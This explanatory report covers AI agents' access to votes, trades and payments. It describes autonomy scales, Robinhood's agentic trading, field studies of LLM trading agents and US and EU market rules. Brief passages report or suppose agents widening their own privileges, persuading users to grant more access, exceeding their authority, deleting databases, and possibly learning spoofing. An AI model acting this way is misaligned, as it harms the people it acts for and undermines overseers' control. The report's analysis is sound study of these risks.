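# AI agents in elections, markets and government: what they can control, what limits them, and what may widen their access

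## What counts as access to a political or economic lever?

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal someone has set. Agents can now place trades, spend money, text voters and draft official documents, but the law still reserves votes, public office, company directorships and most ownership for people and their organisations. So when an agent takes an important action in a market or a government, a person or organisation usually still holds the legal power and has let the agent use it.

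A lever is a means by which a decision binds or influences other people, such as a vote, a trade, a payment, a contract, a campaign message or an official ruling. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. "Access" to a lever can range from suggesting how the principal should use it to owning it. People who disagree about whether AI systems have such access may therefore mean different levels of access.

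### How an agent acts

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A language model needs tools to do these things because by itself it only produces output, mostly text.

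Suppose someone asks an agent to pay an electricity bill. The surrounding software gives the model the request and a list of available tools, perhaps one that searches email and one that makes payments. The model writes a request to search the mailbox. A separate program, the controller, checks the request, runs the search and returns the result to the model as text. The model then has the amount due and writes a second request, for a payment. The cycle continues until the payment goes through or the agent gets stuck. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes this loop as assess, act, observe, reassess. A chatbot without tools could write an equally good plan for paying the bill but couldn't carry it out.

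The payment also requires a credential, meaning a password, card number or digital token that shows the bank the order comes from someone entitled to give it. The US rules on electronic transfers use the term "access device" for a "card, code, or other means of access to a consumer's account", as quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. The agent does not have to hold the credential itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the technical work, describes designs in which an intermediary keeps the password and handles the agent's requests without revealing it.

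Some tools only read or analyse information, while others change something outside the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. The paper estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran the tool, and 90% of downloads were of software-related tools, so the figures are limited as direct evidence about money or politics. But much of the growth came from general tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools can reach whatever their user can reach by clicking, which may include a bank's website.

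### Holding power, lending it and swaying it

In ordinary speech, an agent is someone with permission to act for another. Greg Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for the US brokerage regulator FINRA, contrasts this meaning with that of "AI agent", a program that can complete tasks without human intervention. The technical definition does not require anyone to have authorised the program.

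Formal authority is a power that the law recognises in its holder, such as a citizen's power over her ballot or a saver's power over the money in her account. Delegated authority is power that the legal holder keeps but lets an agent use. A campaign delegates authority when it lets an agent text voters from the campaign's number, as does a shop when it lets an agent order stock. Influence is an effect on other people's decisions without authority over them. A chatbot's answer about a candidate may change someone's vote, and its comparison of two pension funds may change where she puts her savings.

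One action can combine these. For example, the campaign's agent uses its delegated authority over a phone number to influence voters, who can still ignore it. Influence also needs the least access. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system that can only produce text still has indirect effects when people rely on its recommendations.

A principal should not be able to give an agent more power than the principal has. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives organisations this rule of thumb in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). For example, a treasurer who may spend $10,000 should not be able to give an agent a $50,000 limit. The same problem arises when one agent passes work to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a cryptographic token that carries its own limits, so that passing it on cannot widen the permissions.

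Outsiders often cannot tell that a person has delegated a task to an AI agent. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents frequently impersonate their users, for instance by operating a browser, and the website has no clear sign that software is acting. The paper proposes a token that identifies both the user and the agent. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a bank or website should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents, and what that person has allowed.

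### A five-step scale of control

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and driving automation has its own levels. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These terms are not used consistently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which the "consultant" is the AI system rather than the user.

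These scales mostly measure how much a person takes part while the work is going on. For a political or economic lever it also matters who fixes the limits and who owns the power, so the scale used here runs as follows:

1. The agent advises.
2. The agent prepares an action, and a person approves it before it takes effect.
3. The agent acts alone within limits that someone else has fixed.
4. The agent acts alone and sets its own limits.
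5. The agent holds the power in its own name.

Take an invented saver, Ana, who has $20,000 in a savings account and wants a better interest rate without running short of cash.

At step one, she shows the agent her statement, and it recommends moving $8,000 to another bank. The money stays where it is unless she acts. If she goes ahead, she gives the order herself and is responsible for it.

At step two the agent fills in the transfer form, but the money doesn't move until Ana presses "confirm". This arrangement, in which a person must approve each action before it takes effect, is called a human in the loop. Ana can block any transfer, and she is responsible for those she approves. The arrangement protects her only if she pays attention, and after forty sensible transfers she may approve the next one without reading it. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping, and IMDA advises organisations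 to keep approval requests short and to audit how well approvers are doing. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them had stopped approving each action and were monitoring the agent as it worked instead.

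At step three, Ana allows the agent to move up to $500 a month into better-paying accounts, provided that $5,000 always stays put. Nobody approves the individual transfers. She can withdraw the permission, and the bank can refuse a transfer that breaks the limits, but a transfer within them will normally go through before anyone reviews it. If the bank's software enforces the $500 cap, the agent cannot exceed it through that account, whatever the model produces. But the agent could exceed a cap written only in its instructions by misreading them once.

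Now suppose the agent misreads it and moves $5,000 into an account with a heavy exit fee. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes the law between a US customer and her bank as largely settled: a customer who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what it does with them unless she has told the bank that the permission has ended or the bank has breached its own security procedures. The underlying rule is Regulation E, published in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. Its definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the access device, until she notifies the bank.

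US retail banks are less sure. Their trade group, the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), concluded after a symposium with technology companies, payment networks and consumer advocates that the existing rules have an "uncertain application" to payments by agents. The wording of Regulation E gives some ground for doubt, because the copy that Lexaris hosts defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software. A court might treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received Ana's credentials, or it might treat the transfer as Ana's own. Either way, her bank would probably not have to cover her loss, which favours Goodwin's view in a simple case like this one but does not settle what happens when a criminal hijacks the agent.

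Ana may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but Goodwin finds that the statutes don't address such a claim. The outcome would depend on what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Even an agent that stays within its limits can cause a dispute. Goodwin gives the example of a flight booking that meets every condition the traveller set but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags.

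At step four, Ana tells the agent to manage her savings as it sees fit. It can raise its own monthly cap, shrink the cash reserve and open accounts for her elsewhere. She can read the activity log, revoke the permission or ask her bank to freeze the account, but these remedies are blunt and mostly come after the agent has acted. If it has opened accounts at four other banks, she has to find them first. Ana is still responsible for everything the agent does, including decisions whose limits she never knew, so the gap between who decides and who is responsible is widest at this step. Feng and colleagues' scale would not separate this step from step three, because Ana could be a mere observer in both, even though a mistake could cost her $500 at step three and all her savings at step four.

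At step five, the agent itself is the bank's customer. Ana can't revoke its access, because she never had power over the account. A court or the bank could presumably freeze the account, as it could any other customer's. The agent would have to pay its debts from its own assets, and no principal would be liable for the rest. This would require the law to grant the agent legal personhood, meaning that it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.

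Most recorded use falls well below the top of the scale. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. Its own model made these classifications from single calls in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the estimates are weak evidence about use in banks or ministries.

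### Why access is a separate question from ability

A system's ability stays much the same wherever it is installed, but its permissions depend on the setting. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, gives the example of a machine that can administer medication but is not thereby entitled to do so in a clinic. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides access further into affordances (the resources and openings a system has for affecting the world) and permissions (what it may do with them). An agent that can open and read a social media site still needs permission to post there, and that permission has no effect if the agent cannot connect to the site.

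So a highly capable system can do little directly without credentials. Agents routinely run into this limit. When Anthropic looked at why Claude Code stops work on its own, 12% of the stops were requests for missing credentials or access. Even if Ana's agent were a better investor than any fund manager, at step one it still could not move her money without her.

The reverse case is more worrying. If a crude program has Ana's banking password, a bug can make it empty her account. Stein cites agents in live use that mistakenly deleted working databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes the damage to the tools they had for irreversible actions. None of this required unusual skill. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions but not necessarily the leak, because an agent that can read records may still expose them.

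Autonomy, the extent to which an agent works without its user, varies independently of both. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision. In their comparison, an agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator is more autonomous than one that has many tools but asks before using them, even though the first agent can affect far less.

Access also depends on whether particular institutions grant it. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes banks, cloud providers and software platforms as gatekeepers because their rules determine what an agent can reach. Some brokers now let agents access customers' accounts. A broker that refuses keeps out even highly capable agents, at least if they identify themselves as agents.

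The separation is not perfect. People tend to give more access to systems that perform well, and some grants of access lead to others. Stix and colleagues note that an agent that manages credentials may be able to widen its own privileges. They also warn that more advanced systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access.

Researchers on catastrophic risk study access partly because an AI system's permissions are easier to inspect than its abilities, and people can change them now. Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research found no consensus on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, or at what level those abilities become dangerous. Access also matters to researchers who study gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose influence over society as AI replaces human work and decisions in many small steps, without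 a sudden takeover.

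## How do AI agents trade and spend money, and how well do they do it?

AI agents can buy shares, trade cryptocurrency and pay for goods by card, usually with money a customer has set aside for them in a separate account. Tests up to the summer of 2026 provide little evidence that they trade well. In the most detailed record of agents at work, most accounts on one platform lost money, and agents on another did worse than ordinary people trading in the same market.

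### One order on Robinhood

Robinhood (2026), a US broker popular with small investors, opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on 27 May. The service, Agentic Trading, launched as a beta, or trial version, for shares only. Suppose Ana, the saver from the previous section, wants an agent to buy $100 of a company's shares whenever the price drops by 2% or more in a day. Robinhood's customer guide, *Agentic Trading overview*, gives almost the same instruction as an example.

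Ana first has to connect the agent. She picks an AI product, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, and gives it the web address of Robinhood's MCP server, a program that receives and answers agents' requests. She then logs in to Robinhood on a desktop computer to authorise the connection, opens a separate "Agentic" account and deposits, say, $1,000.

The agent can trade only in that account, and the broker's own systems enforce the restriction. But Robinhood says a connected agent can see the account numbers, balances, holdings and order histories of all the customer's accounts. Once this information reaches an AI provider, that provider's terms govern it, according to the launch statement.

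When the price drops, the agent uses the tools that Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes. One tool returns the current price. Another checks whether Ana can buy a fraction of a share, which matters if a whole one costs more than $100. The agent can also look up how much cash is available and simulate the order to check for warnings before placing it. Robinhood passes the order to a trading firm or an exchange, and Ana gets a notification on her phone. The trade also appears in an activity feed, next to the account's profit or loss.

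At launch, the agent seems to have shown Ana a preview of the order if she had told it she wanted to approve each trade. Robinhood warned that if she had told it to act without asking, it could trade without her confirmation. Her instruction therefore moved the agent between steps two and three of the scale in the previous section. A preview from the agent protects her less than an approval required by the broker, because an agent that fails to ask can still place the order.

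Ana can disconnect the agent with one tap, which stops new orders but doesn't undo completed trades. She gets notifications only after a trade has happened. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and it makes customers responsible for every trade their agents place. Liability is covered in the next section.

### Giving an agent a card

Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day. The customer connects an agent to a virtual card with its own number and sets a spending limit that the agent can't change. She can also require her approval for every purchase. By default the agent can't see her main card number or anything else in her Robinhood accounts, so it sees much less of her information than it would through the trading service.

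Before a card sale goes through, the shop sends the card number and the amount over a payment network to the issuing bank, which accepts or refuses the payment. Coastal Community Bank issues Robinhood's Gold Card under a licence from Visa. If the agent has its own number, the issuer's side can apply a limit to the agent's number alone, and the customer can delete that number without cancelling the card in her wallet.

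Robinhood suggests that a customer might tell an agent to buy a pair of trainers once the price falls below $300, or to order the ingredients for a cake for no more than $50. A spending limit can keep the cake order under $50, but it can't stop the agent from buying the wrong flour. The customer has to catch that mistake when approving the purchase or dispute it afterwards. Agents that run whole shops, described in a later section, make such choices many times a day.

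Robinhood promises in its launch statement that, in a dispute, support staff can review "exactly what you asked the agent to do" and compare it with what the agent did. In disclosures on the same page, it states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents. These statements could both be true if staff look at the records only after a complaint. But the customer gives her instructions to an agent in another company's product, so Robinhood may have only the part that reached its own server.

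### Wider access, small sums

Robinhood built the first version for a small group. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a product vice president at the company, told Fortune (2026) that it wanted early adopters to "bring their own tools" and hoped to learn from them. By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts, according to the technology news site The Information. Robinhood had 27.7 million customers in all at the time.

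Robinhood soon let agents trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price, and gave them access to company earnings and more market data. The comparison site Finder reports that agents can now trade cryptocurrency too. Options weaken the protection of a separate account because some options strategies can lose more than the customer invested, according to Robinhood's disclosures.

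On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app, so customers no longer need an outside AI product. By then more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for the new agents, advertises trade approvals that are on by default, although Finder found that approvals were still rolling out. The page lists continuous and scheduled trading as "coming soon".

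The sums are still small. Robinhood said on its October results call that agent accounts held over $250 million, according to the Chinese translation in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, or roughly $1,700 for each customer with an agent account. Fatehpuria told The Information in July that most customers were experimenting. Some used the accounts mainly for research, and others had different agents compete or compared an agent's results with their own.

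Robinhood earns much of its trading revenue from firms that pay to receive its customers' orders. These firms profit from the gap between buying and selling prices, and they do best when customers don't know anything that will soon move the price. The Information points out that the firms might pay less for agents' orders if agents react to news faster than people do, or more if the agents' strategies are easy to predict. In time those payments could show whether agents have an edge, but in July the feature was too new for anyone to tell.

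Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports similar offers from the brokers Webull, Public.com and eToro, and says the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced "Coinbase for Agents" in June. It says regulatory questions and fear of risk are holding back older brokers such as Schwab and E*TRADE.

Robinhood may also let agents trade in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. At launch, it named these "event contracts" among the products it planned to open to agents. Claims that agents already make 30% or more of prediction-market trades come mostly from vendors and deserve little weight unless their sources explain how they counted. A proper count would have to separate AI agents from simpler trading bots, but trade records don't normally show what kind of software, if any, made the decision. Robinhood's event-contract trading grew about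 sevenfold in a year, according to 金融界's translation, but that figure includes trades by both people and agents.

### What thousands of agents did with the money

The fullest account of deployed trading agents is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026). Their laboratory, DX Research Group, runs both platforms in the study, and outsiders can see only summary data from the second. The results are more credible because they reflect poorly on the platforms. However, the laboratory builds the software that surrounds the AI model, so it has an interest in the study's main conclusion that this software matters more than the model.

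On the first platform, DX Terminal Pro, people put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts and left the trading to agents for 21 days in February and March 2026. Every agent ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B. About every five minutes, each agent could wait or trade any of twelve memecoins, which are tokens whose value depends mostly on their popularity.

Only 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit, and the median account lost about half of its money. Owners still withdrew 92% of the total cryptocurrency they had deposited, so a minority of accounts, probably including large ones, must have done much better than the median. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying a token and selling it again lost about 4.5% even if its price didn't change, and the platform periodically eliminated the weakest token. People might also have lost money under the contest's rules, but the paper has no human comparison for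 this platform.

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour, making 441 purchases a minute at the peak. Financial regulators worry about herding, in which many participants make the same trade at once, because it can amplify price swings. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 bursts of selling, in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes, and found that the accounts' holdings grew more alike over the three weeks.

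All these agents used the same model and could trade only twelve tokens, so they probably herded more than a mixed group of agents would in the stock market. Even these agents didn't always trade in the same direction, since about 93% of trades fell in five-minute periods that had both buying and selling.

Trading on the second platform, DXAP, is closer to ordinary speculation. Between June and August 2026, its users created between 500 and 599 agents, with about a hundred active at once. The agents traded on an exchange called Hyperliquid, using perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. Most accounts held $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices, while a few users traded with small sums of real money.

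Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades. Retail traders, individuals who trade for themselves, made money on 50% of theirs in the same market. Both groups held their positions for roughly two hours. Over a week, 15% of the agents' accounts were in profit, compared with 53% of the retail accounts.

The agents' 41% comes from only 353 trades. If the trades were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. But trades on the same day rise and fall with the same market, and Barton and colleagues estimate that ignoring this makes such margins about two and a half times too narrow. Adjusting for that would widen the margin to about thirteen points, more than the nine-point gap. The retail traders also came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may not represent everyone who trades there.

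The longer record is stronger evidence. By late July the agents had lost $217,000, most of it simulated, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. A count on 12 July showed no user in profit. Conditions in the simulation were also more favorable than on a real exchange. It let agents trade at exactly the quoted price, charged none of the regular payments that holders of these contracts make to one another, and was slower to close failing positions.

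### The same bet in calm and stormy markets

Much of the damage came from leverage, which means trading with more than one's own money. With $1,000 and a leverage of five, a trader controls a position worth $5,000. If the price rises by 4%, she gains $200, or 20% of her stake, and if it falls by 4%, she loses the same amount. A fall of 20% would wipe out the stake, so the exchange closes the position a little before that point, which traders call liquidation. On DXAP, a liquidation cost the agent the money behind that position but not the whole account.

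A careful trader uses less leverage, and so borrows less, when prices swing more. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 completed positions into six groups by volatility, the size of recent price swings. A typical hourly move was about 0.3% in the least volatile group and about 1.75% in the most volatile. With a leverage of five, those moves would change the trader's stake by about 1.5% and almost 9%, respectively.

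The agents' median leverage was five in all six groups, and they took larger positions in the more volatile markets, with a median of about $5,000 compared with $3,500 in the calmest group. The exchange forcibly liquidated 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile, and the median loss grew from 0.1% to 1%.

Liquidations were rare, at 205 of the 6,400 positions, but they made up 74% of the money lost on losing trades. Agents that chased recent price rises and had their trading-frequency setting at maximum held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations. Agents that chased rises at lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. These shares are uncertain because there were so few liquidations, though the pattern held when the researchers compared positions day by day.

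### Why settings and layout shaped the trades

Owners on both platforms could steer an agent by moving five sliders (trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification) and by writing a strategy in ordinary language. At each turn the software combined the slider settings and the strategy with market information into a prompt for the model.

On DXAP, each step up the risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4, for example from 5 to 5.4. Recent results and market conditions had much smaller effects. Written strategies also mattered when they were exact. If an owner named a leverage figure, the agent followed it closely.

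The market information included a leaderboard of the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most heavily traded assets. Nearly half of the agents' new positions were in assets on the leaderboard, compared with about 9% if they had chosen at random. Agents bought the third-biggest riser, which was on the leaderboard, 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was not, although the two were otherwise much alike. The leaderboard is the most likely cause of this difference, because nothing else changes so sharply between third and fourth place. The researchers estimate that choosing differently would have saved a modest amount, at most about $17,000.

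A designer who shows three names instead of four can redirect money without changing the owner's strategy, because the displayed names are already in the model's input. The model can look up other names, but that takes an extra step.

On DX Terminal Pro, the sliders limited how much written instructions could change an agent's trading. Agents at the lowest activity setting whose owners insistently told them to trade still did so in only about 4% of their turns, compared with 1.5% for others. On DXAP, owners' written strategies often overrode the frequency slider and made agents trade much more than the setting implied. The same five sliders had different effects because the developers had connected them differently, which owners could not have known from looking at them.

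Attempts to improve the agents' behaviour had similar results. Some agents calculated in writing how far the price could move before liquidation, but took positions of the same size anyway. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of those positions, compared with 1.2% for agents that hadn't done the calculation. Barton and colleagues think agents did the calculation mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

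An automatic exit did better in the researchers' calculations. Closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved results by an average of 0.39% per position, mostly by avoiding liquidations. No exit rule they tried would have made the agents profitable. Software failures also disabled this protection in practice, as when a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without automatic exits during one 48-hour period.

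An agent can also keep following written instructions after its owner withdraws them. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and it was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. The strategy probably persisted in the agent's memory, a store of notes that it carried from one turn to the next. For Ana, disconnecting the agent would be more reliable than deleting an instruction.

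### Do more capable models trade better?

Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 situations from their platform to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two cheaper models from the Qwen3.7 family. All three fell about 2.6% short of the best achievable result, with no measurable difference between them. Claude Fable 5 was more consistent, changing its choice in 35% of cases when the researchers repeated a situation and required a trade, compared with 90% to 95% for the Qwen models. But its choices were no better, and its run cost $204, compared with $8 for one of the Qwen models.

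This is some evidence that cleverness doesn't help much with trades lasting a few hours, where prices may be close to unpredictable. It's weaker evidence about investing in general, because the models saw only the information the platform had captured. A model that was better at research had no chance to find something the others had missed.

Live tests with simulated money give models more freedom. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, gave five models accounts that traded six cryptocurrencies and seventeen US shares from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Each agent started a new round of decisions every four hours. The researchers ran each model as a basic agent and in four other versions, which had a memory, a list of trading rules, a large set of extra tools, or a team of specialised agents under a manager. These were the returns over the month, in per cent, as Zhao and colleagues report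 them:

| Model | Basic | Memory | Trading rules | Extra tools | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.12 | 1.78 | 5.77 | 7.09 | 3.60 |
| Grok 4.20 | −2.07 | 0.84 | 3.09 | 7.79 | no result |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 1.99 | 5.74 | 5.73 | 5.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.46 | 2.14 | 3.50 | no result | 6.03 |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.83 | 0.33 | 4.42 | 2.55 | 2.44 |

All but two of these accounts made money, but so did buying and holding the assets. The models also ranked differently depending on the version of the agent. Between the basic version and the one with extra tools, Qwen3-Max fell from first place to last and Grok rose from last to first. The rankings also kept changing during the month.

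Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, ran a seven-week test of US share trading that ended on 9 January. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 4.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1%, although both scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on general tests of ability.

The paper's explanation is that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to repeat the market's prevailing view, sold during a brief fall and then missed the recovery. That may be right about those seven weeks, but each model had only one account, so luck could explain the ranking just as well. When Barton and colleagues ran identical agents fifteen minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other gained $21. DeepSeek's lead didn't carry over to LiveMACE, where a later version lost a little money as a basic agent. Newer models have since replaced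 the ones in both tests, so the results don't show how well current models would do.

Crowdfund Insider, by contrast, writes that there are several examples of agentic trading beating the market. Many published results are hard to judge because of how the researchers tested the agents. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies, 80 of which tested an agent's trades in a live, simulated or historical market. Only 47 of those 80 stated their trading costs. An agent that gains 0.05% per trade before costs will lose money if each trade costs 0.1%, so a profit reported without stated costs may not be a profit. Testing only on companies that survived also makes past investments look better than they were, and 48 of the 80 studies reported a safeguard against this.

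Someone who gives an agent money may learn less from its returns than from whether it keeps to its limits. In the LiveMACE version with trading rules, a separate program checked each round of decisions against the rules the agents were never supposed to break. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept to all of them in 89% of rounds, GPT-5.4 in 68% and Qwen3-Max in 61%. DeepSeek-V3.2 made almost exactly the same return as GPT-5.4 but kept to the rules in 88% of rounds, a difference an owner would not have noticed by looking only at her balance.

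GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often broke the limit on how much of the account could be in one asset. In many cases they had miscalculated the total of the new order and their existing holdings, rather than ignored the rule. A broker's software could calculate that total and refuse any order that would exceed the limit.

Repeated orders are harder to catch. Zhao and colleagues left out one Gemini run because the simulated account was slow to update after a trade. The agent saw no change in its holdings, assumed the order had not gone through and placed it again several times. The researchers treated this as a fault in their platform and fixed it, but a real broker's records can lag too. Each repeated order may be valid by itself, so a check on individual orders could let them all through until the money ran out.

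## What limits apply to AI agents in financial markets?

Most limits on AI agents in financial markets come from rules regulators wrote for brokers and ordinary trading software. These rules can stop an oversized order or pause a collapsing market, whatever produced the orders. They give less guidance on who pays when a customer's own agent trades badly, and they have not yet been tested by many similar agents selling at once.

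### Checks on orders

An agent in the LiveMACE test kept placing the same order, a problem that US market rules already address. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, adopted a market access rule requiring any broker with a direct connection to an exchange to check every order before sending it. The broker's systems must refuse orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit, have an absurd price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer.

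The checks on an agent's orders protect the broker and the market from large errors, but they weren't designed to judge whether a trade is good for the customer. Suppose Ana's agent misplaces a decimal point and tries to buy $100,000 of shares with $1,000 in the account. The broker refuses the order. But if the agent buys $100 of the wrong company's shares on ten separate days, the checks will probably let every order through, because Ana can afford each one and none of them looks odd.

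These controls also work only if the broker builds them properly. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest US trading firms, installed new software and left old code running on one of its servers. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC later fined the firm $12 million for breaking the market access rule, which was already in force at the time.

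The European Union has had detailed rules for algorithmic trading since 2018. They cover trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement, a definition that fits an AI agent well. A firm that trades this way must tell its regulator, test its software and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. It must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat before the system shuts off until a member of staff restarts it. This limit would have caught the LiveMACE fault. However, the duties apply to investment firms, so they don't cover a saver who connects an agent to her own account.

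The US has a similar gap. FINRA, the brokerage regulator, requires the people at its member firms who design trading algorithms to register as securities traders. An engineer at an AI company may have more influence over how Ana's agent trades than anyone at her broker, but doesn't work for a member firm and so doesn't have to register.

### The flash crash and trading halts

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. In a joint report, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, traced the fall to an ordinary selling program at a time when investors were nervous.

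An investment company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

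The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover because many firms had withdrawn their offers to buy, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. The cause is still disputed. The exchange's owner rejected the emphasis on a single seller, and a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day.

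US share markets already had a rule that halted trading after a 10% fall, but the crash did not reach that threshold. Regulators lowered it, so trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Regulators also set a price band for each share. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

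These halts are triggered by prices, so they apply equally to people, simple programs and AI agents. But they don't cover cryptocurrency markets, which run day and night without a common halt. The most extreme behaviour by agents on record happened in those markets, including the rush by 1,544 agents into one token.

### Who answers for an agent's trade?

If Ana's agent makes a bad trade, she will usually bear the loss. Robinhood's terms make her responsible for every order, and Regulation E, the electronic payments rule described in the first section, excludes purchases of securities. To recover the money, she would need to show that the broker or the agent's developer had broken a duty of its own.

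Brokers have several such duties. In *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, the regulator FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, meaning they apply to AI as to any other tool. One rule requires each firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business. FINRA warns that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" and that long chains of reasoning can make their actions hard to trace. It suggests that firms track what agents do, restrict their actions and decide where a person should step in. These suggestions are mainly about agents that firms develop or use themselves.

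SEC Chairman Atkins (2026) took a similar position in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a few weeks before Robinhood opened its platform to agents. He said that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy, and he promised not to dictate which models they use. But it is hard to decide who deploys the tool when Ana picks Claude or ChatGPT and connects it to her broker.

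Under an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest, a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. If an outside AI agent chose the shares, Robinhood can argue that it recommended nothing, so the rule doesn't apply. That argument looks weaker for the agents Robinhood has built into its own app since September, because Robinhood supplies the software that makes the choice.

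Seven House Democrats raised these problems with the SEC in a letter on 23 June 2026, which Rep. Foster's office (2026) published. They noted that platforms disclaim any duty to "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these agents". They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's obligations, and whether the SEC has required safeguards such as transaction logs or limits on order size. They requested answers to their 13 questions by 31 July and urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025.

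An agent or its developer might have to register as a broker or investment adviser. US law defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. A developer could argue that it sells a general-purpose assistant and that the customer chose to use it to trade shares. But the agent reads Ana's balance and holdings and picks a trade specifically for her, which is close to what a human adviser does. The case for registration would be much stronger for a company that marketed its agent for investing. If developers of general-purpose agents had to register too, they would probably either accept an adviser's duties or stop their agents from trading.

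US law bans spoofing, a form of market manipulation in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they can trade. An agent might start placing such orders because it finds that they move the price in its favour, even if its owner never suggested it. Prosecutors would then struggle to prove that any person had the required intent. Regulators could still penalise a firm for poor supervision without proving intent, but retail customers have no comparable duty to supervise.

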